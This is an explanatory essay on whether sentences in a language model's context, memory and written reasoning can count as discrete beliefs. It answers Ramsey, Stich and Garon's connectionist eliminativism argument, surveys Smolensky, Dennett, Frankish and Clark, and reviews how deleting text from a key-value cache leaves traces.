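# Text in context, retrieved memory and written reasoning as belief stores in language models

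## The argument from neural networks against belief, and the proposal that text answers it

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, draws on two sorts of information. Some is stored in the network as a very large set of numbers fixed by training. The rest reaches the model as text: the user's question, documents found by a search, notes saved from earlier sessions, and the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The numbers seem to hold everything the model has learned mixed together, whereas text comes in separate sentences that a person can read, add or delete. An argument published in 1990 about far smaller networks gives a reason to think this difference matters to whether such a system has beliefs.

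The background to that argument is a dispute over whether beliefs exist. People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and desires, as when they say that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, since each is an attitude (believing, wanting, hoping) towards a proposition, and they call this everyday way of explaining people folk psychology, or common sense psychology. Eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires, as common sense conceives them, do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* compares them with demons. People once explained strange behaviour by possession, but they stopped believing in demons because modern theories of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome contain nothing that anyone could sensibly identify with one. Physics also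 overturned much of what people thought about light, but it identified light with electromagnetic radiation, and nobody concluded that light does not exist. An eliminativist has to show that beliefs are like demons in this respect, and that a later theory of the mind will contain nothing that could sensibly be identified with them.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if a certain kind of neural network turns out to be the right account of human memory, then eliminativism about propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, is right too. They thought it too early to tell whether such networks are the right account. A reader who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs could accept this conditional and conclude that human memory does not work like those networks. Ramsey and colleagues expected some critics of connectionism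 (the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks) to reason this way.

### What common sense asks of a belief

The argument depends on the claim that beliefs would have to be functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that play a causal role in producing other attitudes and, eventually, behaviour. Ramsey and colleagues call this claim propositional modularity and explain it mostly through everyday cases.

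Ramsey, Stich and Garon call beliefs functionally discrete, meaning only that a person can gain or lose one while the others stay as they were. For example, it makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. They accept that beliefs can still depend on one another. Nobody could believe that the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about keys and refrigerators, and on learning where the keys are, Henry may also conclude that they are not in his jacket. But he may not draw such conclusions, and he can believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator while still searching the bedroom for them.

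Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, pointed out that, strictly speaking, Henry never loses exactly one belief. If he forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. The sensible reading is that a belief can come or go without affecting beliefs that have no logical connection to it.

Beliefs are also semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content, which people use to predict what will happen. Someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and who then comes to believe that there is snow there, will typically conclude that the train will be late. That generalisation covers everyone who holds those two beliefs, however much they differ otherwise. Philosophers call a predicate "projectable" when it can be used in a law-like generalisation, and folk psychology treats "believes that the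 train will be late" as projectable.

The causal part is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose Alice went to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it from there. She also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be in. Either desire, with its matching belief, could have led her to go. Yet people assume there is a fact about whether one pair or both did, and that one could in principle find out. The e-mail may have played no part on this occasion, even though she would have gone to send it had the assistant been away.

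Inspector Clouseau's case is the same, but with beliefs in place of desires. The butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. He may even have known about the hotel for months without using that knowledge in this inference. Both cases require that there be a fact about which stored proposition was active in producing a given answer and which was idle. This requirement can be called causal separability.

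Most psychological models of memory before connectionism fitted this picture well. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the rest of the network, and a search can finish without activating the node for "cats have paws". Other models store beliefs as sentence-like strings of symbols, and activate one by copying it from a large long-term memory into a much smaller working memory.

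### Networks A and B

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, which is just a number, and each connection has a number of its own, its weight. To get its activation, a unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight on the connection, adds up the results along with a constant of its own (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed function f:

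aⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ + bⱼ)

Input units take their activations from outside the network, output units give the answer, and any units in between are called "hidden". Activations change with every input, but the weights and biases, which hold whatever the network has learned, stay fixed after training.

Ramsey and colleagues' argument applies only to networks that meet three conditions. First, information is widely distributed across the weights and biases, so no part of the network holds a particular proposition. Second, individual hidden units do not stand for anything easily named, a property described as "subsymbolic", a term from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. Third, the modeller offers the network as a theory of cognition itself, in competition with models such as semantic networks. This third condition concerns how one interprets the network, and the argument fails without it, because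 a network that merely implements a system of stored sentences, as a chip implements a spreadsheet, still contains those sentences at a higher level of description.

As a concrete example, they built a network called Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to classify sixteen propositions about animals, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur", "Fish have gills") and six false ("Cats have gills", "Fish have fleas"). They encoded each proposition as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They used backpropagation, an algorithm that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error in the output, and stopped when every true proposition gave an output above 0.9 and every false one an output below 0.1. The trained network also classified propositions outside its training set,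 with "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

So Network A has, in some sense, stored the information that dogs have fur. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, it has done so with 68 weights and five biases. According to Ramsey and colleagues, none of those 73 numbers in particular is the belief, because any one weight helps to encode many propositions and any one proposition depends on weights all over the network. For example, the first two input units are on for dogs, cats and fish, so every weight leading out of those two units enters into the calculation for every proposition on the list. Because no separate part of the network stores "Dogs have paws", one cannot ask whether the network used it in judging that dogs have fur, the way one can ask whether Clouseau used his belief about the hotel.

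Network B had the same design and training, with the proposition "Fish have eggs" added to the training set. In a semantic network, this would add one node. Here the differences were many and widespread, and none of them was the belief that fish have eggs. This comparison proves less than it may seem to, because two networks that start from different random weights can end up with different weights throughout, even after training on identical data. The argument against belief depends mainly on the sharing of weights inside a single network.

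Network B does, however, illustrate the point about projectability. A third network trained on a few more or a few fewer propositions would also store the information that dogs have fur, but it would differ from A and B as much as they differ from each other. In connectionist terms, these networks have nothing in common that would make them a kind. Ramsey and colleagues call them "a chaotically disjunctive set". Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine psychological kind, but they would not be one if their brains worked like these networks.

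### Where else the beliefs might be

Ramsey and colleagues consider the objection that the network may contain beliefs nobody has spotted, and they illustrate it with a word processor. A computer may store the parts of a sentence at physically distant memory addresses, linked in such complicated ways that even someone with a full printout of the memory could hardly say where the sentence is. The sentence is still a discrete item, because someone who knew enough could erase it and leave the others untouched. A neural network might contain a hidden discrete code in the same way. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument to show this is impossible and that the discovery of such a code would seriously undermine their case, but they insist that the critic must give some reason to think it likely.

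Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, claimed to have a concrete counterexample to the idea that when several representations share the same units and connections, all of them are causally active whenever one is. Egan takes their very simple network to show that one can add or delete a single representation even when it is spread across the network. Whether the separable parts of that network are really distributed is still disputed. Either way, the concession makes the 1990 argument testable, because critics can see from it what evidence to look for.

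A more specific suggestion is that the belief is a pattern of activations. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in four-dimensional space, and since each proposition has its own point, that point could be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues find this singularly implausible, because beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but had not thought about it today until now. An activation pattern exists only while the network has the relevant input. A network like theirs also has at most one pattern at a time, while a person has an enormous number of beliefs at once.

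Perhaps the belief is instead the disposition to produce the pattern. Dispositions persist even when nothing triggers them. A sugar cube is soluble when it is dry, and Network A is disposed to produce a certain pattern when given "Dogs have fur", whatever it is doing now. But the network's dispositions cannot be separated from one another as Clouseau's beliefs can. The same weights underlie its dispositions to respond to the train and to the hotel, so Ramsey and colleagues see no sense in saying that one played a role on Monday while the other stayed idle, and the reverse on Tuesday.

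Some philosophers deny that common sense requires beliefs to be discrete inner states. Egan holds that it places no real constraint on how a mind realises its beliefs. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, holds that belief depends on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, whatever the deep architecture. On these views, tangled weights do not rule out belief, because belief does not require separately stored sentences.

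### How a language model works from text

A language model is a neural network too, with weights and activations in the sense just given, though on a vastly larger scale than Network A. It differs from Network A in what goes in and what comes out. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a plain account of the mechanism. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each token that might come next:

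P(tᵢ | t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for instance, "be" might get the highest probability. To write a passage, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer sequence, so the model's output becomes part of its input.

Training sets the weights by having the network predict the next token in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Further training on sample conversations and on people's rankings of answers turns the result into a usable assistant. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, while the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, depend on the input. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer, using attention to mix in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention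 adds information about the class to the numbers for "it". Software can keep activations for reuse in a key-value cache.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account when it produces the next token. Information that is in neither the window nor the weights does not affect the answer. A parametric fact is one the model learned in training and holds in its weights, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The model cannot know from training where Henry left his car keys this morning. If Henry types "The car keys are in the refrigerator" at the start of a conversation, that is a contextual fact, and the model can use it at once.

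Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a large language model is, strictly speaking, a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token, and that it does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system such as a chatbot app. People also call the larger system a large language model, but the documents, saved notes and conversation logs belong to that system and are not part of the function.

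### The proposal, and four tests for it

Ramsey and colleagues record several complaints against networks like A and B, including that people can learn facts one at a time. Henry readily remembers that the keys are in the refrigerator once he is told, whereas Network A would need massive retraining to take in one more proposition. Ramsey and colleagues did not feel obliged to rebut this in detail because their argument is a conditional, and a conditional with a false antecedent is true. They would therefore "win by default" if such networks proved to be bad models of memory. Like Henry, a language model with a context window can take in one more proposition without retraining, because somebody has typed it.

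The proposal is that text may supply the discrete states that Network A lacked. However tangled its weights are, a system that works from text also has separate sentences to add, delete and consult. Suppose that an assistant program keeps a file of notes on the butler, including "The village hotel is closed for the season" and "The morning train no longer runs". Anyone can delete either line and leave the other. If the program copies the lines into the model's context window and the model answers that the butler is lying, the system resembles Clouseau with his beliefs written down. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) holds that a declarative sentence in such a memory is the best candidate for an artificial agent's belief. On this proposal, the system as a whole is no longer the kind of network that the 1990 conditional is about, so the proposal does not refute the conditional.

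The fact that the file is made of sentences does not settle the matter. A word processor's memory also contains sentences, but nobody credits it with believing the novel typed into it, because those sentences do not lead to further conclusions or to action. The assistant program's sentences may do so, but the part that draws the conclusions is still a neural network. It turns each sentence into activations and mixes those with the activations of everything else in the window, so two sentences that are separate in the file can lose that separation when the network processes them. The 1990 paper's four requirements therefore have to hold of sentences as the system uses them.

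The discreteness requirement, which comes from the example of Henry's nap, is that one item can be added or removed alone. Editing text is easy, so what needs testing is the effect on the model's answers. Removing the line about the hotel should change the answers that depend on it and leave answers about the weather or the train as they were.

Interpretability means that one can read the item as a proposition, which is far easier with an English sentence than with a weight in Network A. But the sentence should also affect the system roughly as its meaning would suggest, and that effect should persist when the sentence is reworded. If a nonsense string in the same position worked just as well, one could infer little about the system's state from the fact that the original was good English.

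Causal separability is harder to establish than it looks. With both lines in the context window, there has to be a fact about whether the model relied on the hotel, on the train or on both. The obvious test is to delete one line and see whether the verdict changes. But an unchanged verdict does not show that the model had not relied on the deleted line. It might have relied on the hotel alone and then, with that line gone, reached the same verdict from the train, just as Alice might have gone to the office for the e-mail even if she had not wanted to see her assistant.

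The definition of propositional modularity does not require beliefs to endure. Ramsey and colleagues add that requirement when they reject activation patterns as beliefs, on the ground that people keep their beliefs while they are not using them. Any proposed alternative to those patterns has to meet the same requirement. A line in a saved file meets it easily, but a line typed into a conversation lasts only as long as the conversation stays in the window, which may be minutes. One difficulty is that what endures may not be what produces the answer. The saved sentence endures but has no effect until the program fetches it, while the activations that produce the answer arise afresh each time, much like the patterns that Ramsey and colleagues rejected.

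## Earlier theories of a neural network that reasons with written sentences

The idea that a neural network could gain discrete states by working with sentences is older than language models. Connectionist networks were good at recognising patterns, but people also do arithmetic and follow instructions one step at a time, so connectionists proposed a version of the idea in the 1980s. Philosophers arrived at a similar two-level picture by asking what people do when they make up their minds. These theories disagree about whether items are kept separate by the symbols themselves, by a policy of using them, or by the way the network reads them.

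### Long multiplication by a network that recognises patterns

Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986), in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, began with a network that settles. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, their name for connectionism.) Its units keep adjusting one another's activations until they reach a stable pattern, which serves as the network's interpretation of its input and lasts until the input changes. They thought this was a good model of how a chess expert looks at a board and sees the right move, but few people, if any, can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer. They asked how people can do mathematics if the mind's basic operations are not logical, and suspected that the answer lies in people's ability to make physical symbols and work on those.

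Someone who knows long multiplication starts by writing one number under the other. She cannot see the product, but she can see the first step, which is to write a 6 below the 3 and the 2. That changes what is in front of her, and the new arrangement of figures prompts the next step, an 8 for 4 × 2, and then another 6. The next row is the same again, moved one place to the left. In the third row, 3 × 8 makes 24, so she writes 4 and carries 2, and carries on in the same way until the row is complete. Finally, she adds up the columns:

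```
      343
    × 822
   ------
      686
     6860
   274400
   ------
   281946
```

She never has to recognise anything harder than the product of two digits or the sum of a short column. In each cycle she recognises a pattern, writes something down, and takes the altered paper as her next input. She does not need to keep 686 in mind while she works out 274,400, and she can rub out either row without touching the other. The two results are separate because they are separate marks on the paper and she follows a procedure in which she looks at only a few marks at a time.

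People can also do some of this in their heads. To see what follows from "All A are B" and "No C are B", one can draw a circle for A inside a larger circle for B, with a separate circle for C, or just imagine the circles. Rumelhart and colleagues held that imagining the circles derives from experience with drawn ones. They gave a similar account of inner speech, in which a network produces words and then takes those words as input. A language model has a similar loop, in which each new token is added to the text the model processes next. They added that the state behind the words may be much richer than the words, which express only some aspects of it.

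The modellers built a pair of networks that played tic-tac-toe, not a network that multiplies. Each had 67 units: nine for the possible moves, 18 for the pieces on the board and 40 hidden units that detected patterns along the lines. One network chose a move and the other predicted the opponent's reply. Each one's output became the other's input, so they could play a whole game without an outside opponent. This shows that feedback can make a settling network work through a sequence, but not that a network can learn to read and write symbols, because the modellers had assigned units to the squares by hand. They called their wider ideas about thinking "highly speculative".

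### Smolensky's rule interpreter

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) described two processors in the human mind. The intuitive processor handles perception, fluent speech and nearly all skilled performance. The conscious rule interpreter follows verbal instructions in order, as a novice does when solving a physics problem. Such rules are useful to a culture because many people can learn the same rule, use it to check one another's results, and apply it with little experience of the subject.

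Smolensky wanted the same network to process information intuitively and interpret rules, and he explained how it could. Suppose a network that already understands language has memorised the rule "If the product is ten or more, carry the tens". Its connections can re-create the pattern of activity that encodes this rule. When the network gets a product of 24, the part of the pattern that encodes the condition becomes active, and the connections fill in the rest. The whole pattern then stays stable while the network uses its ordinary understanding of language to turn "carry the tens" into an action. The network therefore retrieves the rule by association, which Smolensky counted as an intuitive process.

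He distinguished S-knowledge, which consists of rules that the network retrieves and follows one at a time, from P-knowledge, which takes the network straight from input to output. Repeating a rule aloud usually stores it, at least for a while, but P-knowledge takes long experience to acquire and depends heavily on what else the network has learned. For example, a young child may reliably say "went" and then, after learning many regular verbs, start to say "goed" or "wented", because the connections that produced "went" now compete with strong new ones that add "-ed". S-knowledge is much more like Henry's belief about his car keys, because a person can learn one rule without relearning everything else.

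Smolensky also explained when a known rule is idle. With enough practice, the direct connections finish the task before the slower process can retrieve the first rule. With less practice, the network still retrieves some rules but not others. The rules it followed on a given occasion are then those whose patterns appeared and guided a step. For memorised rules, Smolensky's theory therefore allows a distinction between active and idle dispositions, which Ramsey and colleagues thought made no sense for a network.

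The rules are separate in this way only while they are in use. The same connections can re-create either of two memorised rules, so deleting one rule from storage might damage the other. Rules written on paper, which Smolensky also allowed for, avoid this problem. But all this was still a plan in 1988. Smolensky wrote about representing and interpreting verbal instructions in a network that "we are not actually able to do it now".

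### Opinions and premises

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished beliefs, which he treated as basic dispositions, from opinions, which depend on language. For him, an opinion is a considered commitment to the truth of a sentence. *if you want my opinion* (2007), a guest post on the philosophy blog The Splintered Mind, describes how social pressure often leads people to form opinions. For example, Inspector Clouseau might feel uneasy about the butler. When his superior asks whether the man is lying, he has to stop deliberating, put his unease into words and choose an answer. According to Dennett, this is what people call making up their minds.

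In *Two Contrasts*, Dennett (1991) responded to Ramsey and colleagues, among others, by arguing that folk psychology is mainly a craft, and that a craft can work even if what people say about it is false. *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, a set of university teaching notes on the paper, gives the example of water running across a table. People quickly jump back to stay dry, unless the table has a lip that will catch the water, and they do this without consulting a theory. The same know-how misleads them about siphons. If Dennett is right, propositional modularity could be a mistaken theory of a practice that works. His other distinction, between beliefs and opinions, suggests the further reply that opinions might be discrete even if beliefs are not, because each opinion is a commitment to a particular sentence.

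Keith Frankish developed this second line of thought into a theory of the mind. In *Mind and Supermind*, Frankish (2004) argues that "belief" refers to two types of mental state, and that the human mind has two levels, a basic mind and a supermind. An earlier chapter (1998) had already separated passively formed beliefs from actively formed ones, and identified the active ones with "premising policies". This notion comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's account of acceptance. *Mind and Supermind* follows Cohen in defining acceptance of a proposition as adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. One can do this without believing the proposition in the ordinary way. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of lawyers who accept that their clients are innocent when nobody could believe it.

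Policies can be discrete in a way that Network A's weights are not. Clouseau may decide to treat "The hotel is closed" as a premise, then drop it when he sees lights in the windows, without changing his policy about the train. He may also use the hotel premise, but not the one about the train, when he concludes through conscious reasoning that the butler is lying. Frankish holds that his theory vindicates propositional modularity. He defends a similar thesis about concepts, and says that his defence of that thesis works at the level of the supermind without any claims about the brain. If the same is true of beliefs, people could have discrete beliefs of this second kind even if the brain were as tangled as Network A.

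Reviewers doubted parts of the framework. The *Notre Dame* reviewer found the account of premising suggestive but thought that adding a supermind gained little. Toribio questioned whether all nonconscious beliefs come in degrees, and thought it simply wrong to align conscious belief with all-or-nothing belief. A more pressing difficulty for a text-using machine is that the supermind depends on the basic mind to carry out its policies. Frankish attributes some weakness of will to a basic desire overriding the basic desire to stick to a policy. So adopting a premise does not ensure that one will keep reasoning with it.

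### Language as a tool, and language models as inner speech

Andy Clark's essay *Magic Words* (1998) treats language as a tool that changes the problems a brain has to solve. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner identifies six uses of language in Clark's account. Words help people remember things, simplify their surroundings, coordinate plans and direct their attention. They let a person adopt a solution she might never have reached from her own starting point. They also give her something stable to revise, as when a speaker composes an answer in her head during questions after a talk. Clark compares words to mangrove seeds, which take root in shallow water and gather soil until an island forms. Similarly, a word can come first and other knowledge can collect around it. On this account, the brain can remain a pattern-completing network and still benefit from having discrete words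 to work with.

Some evidence suggests that people do use words like this. Buckner cites experiments by Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues (1999) in which adults had to get their bearings by combining the geometry of a space with other information. They did worse when they also had to repeat distractor sentences. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), however, found that people who report little inner speech did worse on rhyming and verbal memory but not markedly worse at switching between tasks. Buckner concludes that inner speech is one strategy among several, which seems right, since it would be odd to deny that people without an inner monologue can reason.

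He proposes giving a language model the role that inner speech plays in a person, inside a larger system with its own perception, memory and control, rather than asking whether the model is intelligent by itself. He calls the result "Smolensky's dream" because networks can now process the verbal instructions that they could not process in 1988. Companies already direct their chatbots with hidden opening instructions in ordinary English, which work much like a set of rules for Smolensky's interpreter.

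One of Buckner's examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. A person asks it to move all the blocks into mismatching bowls. A vision module adds a description of the scene to a shared text, including that the yellow block is in the yellow bowl. The language model reads this text and writes a goal and then a step, such as moving the yellow block to the blue bowl. Another module then adds whether the step succeeded, and the cycle repeats. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and supplied a hint about why the attempt had failed, the model proposed finding a lighter one. The hint very probably mattered, but showing that would require comparing runs with and without it.

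Buckner also complains that plain language models lack a stable point of view. A chatbot may respond angrily to an insult, but once someone deletes the insult from the text, "the slate is wiped clean". Being able to remove one item and its effects is close to what functional discreteness requires, so this counts in the model's favor on that requirement, even though it counts against seeing the model as a believer with a lasting outlook.

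### What each theory would ask of a machine

The assistant program with its notes on the butler meets the 1986 chapter's standard if writing things down and reading them back lets it solve problems it could not solve in one go. Clark's standard is similar, and neither requires any note to be a belief. Smolensky would want a retrieved rule to govern a particular step, and he would also expect practice to make the rule unnecessary. In a language model with fixed weights, a retrieved rule can govern a step, but practice does not make the rule unnecessary, because following a rule in the context window does not change the model's connections.

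Dennett's and Frankish's theories are harder to satisfy. The program would have to commit itself to "The village hotel is closed for the season" and keep using the sentence as a premise until it had a reason to stop. Buckner describes chatbots that switch between inconsistent positions whenever a user objects, and these do not meet that requirement. He would look to the whole system to meet it, and he suggests that a sentence may count as a step in reasoning only if other modules check it and control its use.

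All of these theories face the objection that the network may blend notes that are separate in the file, so written sentences are discrete only to the extent that the network uses them separately. Long multiplication avoids this problem because each step uses only a few digits. An instruction to treat each note as a separate premise would not solve it, since the network has to read and apply that instruction too. An improvement from writing also does not show that the content of the sentences helped, since some models trained to produce meaningless filler before answering also did better.

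Frankish could reply that the use may be discrete even if the mechanism is not, as long as each premise makes its own difference to what the system concludes. One can test this by secretly changing the 686 in the multiplication to 687 before the person doing the sum adds the columns. If she relies on what is written, she will get 281,947. If she still gets 281,946, she may have remembered the answer and ignored the paper, or she may have read the paper closely, noticed that 343 × 2 cannot end in 7, and corrected the row.

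## How a sentence in the context window is stored as tokens and as activations

A language model processes each token in its context window once and saves some of the activations. When a later token depends on an earlier one, the model uses those saved activations instead of processing the earlier token again. The system therefore stores a sentence in two forms, as text and as activations, and changing one does not automatically change the other.

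### From words to saved keys and values

Suppose Henry types "The keys are in the refrigerator." Software splits this into tokens, probably seven including the full stop. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up an embedding, a long list of numbers fixed by training. The embedding doesn't depend on context, so "keys" has the same one here as in a sentence about pianos.

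The embeddings then pass through the network's layers, usually more than 30 of them. In each layer the network multiplies a token's current list of numbers by three matrices of weights, which gives three new lists: a query, a key and a value. (This sort of key has nothing to do with Henry's keys.) The token's query and the keys of earlier tokens determine how much it takes from each of them, and the values are what it takes. The formula is:

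softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Each row of Q is a query, and the rows of K and V are the keys and values. The T swaps K's rows and columns, so that QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product is found by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each key has d entries, and dividing by √d stops the products from growing too large when keys are long. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each result and divides by the total for that query, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then adds up the values in those proportions. In the models discussed here, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

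In this made-up example, the full stop attends to only three of the words before it, though a real calculation would include the other words and the full stop itself. The full stop's query is (1, 1, 1, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product ÷ √d | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| are | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |
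| refrigerator | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |

The weighted sum at the full stop is 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (0, 0) + 0.665 × (10, 0) = (6.65, 2.45). The first number represents the refrigerator in this example, but individual numbers in a real network may not represent anything so simple.

The network adds this result to the full stop's list of numbers, processes the list a little further and passes it to the next layer, which computes a new query, key and value from it. Software saves the keys and values from every layer in the key-value cache. When Henry later asks "Where are the keys?", the network computes queries for the new tokens, compares them with the saved keys and takes in the saved values. This saves a lot of time because the network doesn't have to process the earlier words again. *CacheBlend* (Yao, Ray and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model Llama-34B can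 take three seconds on one graphics processor to process 4,000 tokens before it writes anything.

The activations also take up far more memory than the text. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on speeding up this processing, gives the size per token as 2 × layers × heads × entries per head × 2 bytes. Heads are attention calculations that run in parallel, each with its own keys and values. A model with 32 layers, eight such heads and 128 entries per head uses 131,072 bytes per token. Henry's sentence has 33 characters, and its cache entries would take up about 900,000 bytes.

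### What deleting from the cache leaves behind

Within a single layer, attention keeps tokens fairly separate. *ResKV* (2026), a paper on shrinking the cache, writes the output for one query as a sum in which each token p has one term above the line and one below:

o = Σₚ exp(aₚ)vₚ / Σₚ exp(aₚ), where aₚ = q·kₚ/√d

Deleting a token's entry removes its two terms. *PeekKV* (2026) points out that exp(aₚ) stays the same for every other token, because their keys and the query have not changed. Only the total changes. If someone deletes the entry for "refrigerator" before the full stop attends to it, "keys" and "are" keep their 2.72 and 1.00, their weights become 0.731 and 0.269, and the full stop receives (0, 7.31), with no contribution from "refrigerator".

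Usually the deletion comes after the next layer has computed a key and a value for the full stop from a list that includes the 6.65. Suppose that this value repeats (6.65, 2.45). Even if someone then deletes every cache entry for "refrigerator", a question that draws on the full stop will still take in the 6.65. If they instead delete the word from the text and have the network process the rest again, the full stop takes in (0, 7.31), which contains nothing from the deleted word. Cache entries for the next sentence also carry information from this one, because its tokens draw on this sentence. Entries for earlier text need no correction, since they never drew on anything after them.

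Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *KVEraser* with long texts containing two sentences that gave different "magic numbers" for the same random string. After the model Qwen3-8B had processed a text, they removed the first sentence and asked for the number. They used 100 texts at each of six lengths, up to about 32,000 tokens. Reprocessing everything after the deleted sentence gave nearly perfect answers. Deleting the sentence's cache entries and closing the gap did not work reliably, and neither did telling the model to ignore the sentence. Recomputing a continuous 15% of the later text was not enough either.

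Closing the gap also moves the later tokens to new positions, which could itself cause errors. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Positions Are Not Facts*. One of their texts says that Mike Mignola created the comic-book character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later update makes Stanton the creator. The researchers blocked all access to the old record of the creator and asked 600 questions of this kind about the facts before the update. With the later cache entries left alone, Qwen3-4B still answered 74% correctly. When they rebuilt those entries with the record hidden and every position unchanged, accuracy fell to 32.7%. Moving the entries without rebuilding them left accuracy at 74%. Two other models showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 80.2% to 60.3% and from 82.3% to 44.8%.

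So the later entries had kept the old link between character and creator. Rebuilding them did not bring the score down to zero, probably in part because the right answer was still named elsewhere in the text in 520 of the 600 cases. Rebuilding also raised Qwen3-4B's score on questions about the current situation from 86.3% to 93.7%, which suggests that the leftover information had interfered with those answers.

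Later cache entries may hold conclusions as well as copies. In the preprint *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models an order's status and a rule that an assistant may cancel an order only if it is pending. (Prefill is the processing of the input before the model writes anything.) Li then changed the status. Updating only the cache entries for the status itself had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's decision. Recomputing everything after the status fully changed the decision to match the new status.

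In a further test, Li kept the status the same and changed one token of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. When Li transplanted the later entries from one text into the other, the reversed decision carried over. These entries must therefore have contained something closer to "refuse the cancellation" than to "the order has shipped". When Li transplanted entries computed for the opposite decision, the models followed the entries and went against the status given in the text.

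The effect has exceptions. In Mistral-7B, updating the status entries alone recovered about 14% of the change in the decision, and the entries for the original fact mattered more when the model only had to repeat a stated detail. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, updating the status entries was enough, apparently because the model used the status again when generating the new tokens.

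*KV-Repurpose* (2026), a paper about testing cache reuse, mentions an incidental observation from development. The developers put a user's name before a passage, along with a request to say the name after the answer, and saved only the cache entries for the passage. When they reused these entries in a new prompt, the model produced the right name for 35 of 100 names, although the passage did not contain it. The original request to repeat the name may have made the leak more likely, but the result still shows that the cache for a passage can contain information that is not in the passage's text.

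Getting one answer right after a deletion may take very little recomputation. In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deleted a sentence and recomputed 2% of the text that followed it, choosing stretches that resembled the question. On a task like the one with magic numbers, five models then gave between 89.6% and 100% correct answers. When the researchers used the same measure of resemblance to choose individual tokens instead, still recomputing 2%, two of the models scored more than 80 points lower. On questions that combine facts from several passages, recomputing 5% gave results close to those of full recomputation.

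This fits with the failure of the 15% repair, because Li and colleagues had recomputed text just after the deletion or near the end, whatever the question was. However, a repair designed for one question leaves at least 95% of the later entries unchanged, so the deleted sentence might still affect the answer to a different question even though it no longer spoils this one. The method that Li and colleagues propose leaves all the later entries unchanged and puts trained activations where the deleted sentence's entries had been, to counteract whatever the later entries retain. This matched full recomputation on the magic numbers but fell short of it on questions about long documents. Where it works, the activations added to the cache make the system answer as if it had forgotten the sentence.

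Deleting a sentence and reprocessing the rest of the text removes it exactly, because the network then does the same calculation as if the sentence had never been there. This can still harm other answers that depend on the deleted text. Zhou and colleagues used pairs of records such as "Duration = 12 hours" followed by "Duration = 18; use the earlier unit". When they deleted the first record and recomputed, Qwen3-32B gave the complete current answer in only 3 of 60 cases, because the unit had been deleted too. It did so in 36 cases when they hid the record but kept the later entries, and in all 60 when they hid only the old number. A person who had read only the second record would not know the unit either, so this is hardly a defect in the network. Discreteness only requires that unrelated beliefs stay as they were.

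### Joining passages that the model processed separately

Services that search a document store put the same passages into many different prompts, so engineers would like to process each passage once and reuse its cache entries. But entries computed in isolation contain no information from the passages that now come before them. *QCFuse* (2026) states that a cache joined from such entries is not equal to the cache from processing the passages together. Deletion causes the opposite problem, because the remaining entries still contain information from the deleted text.

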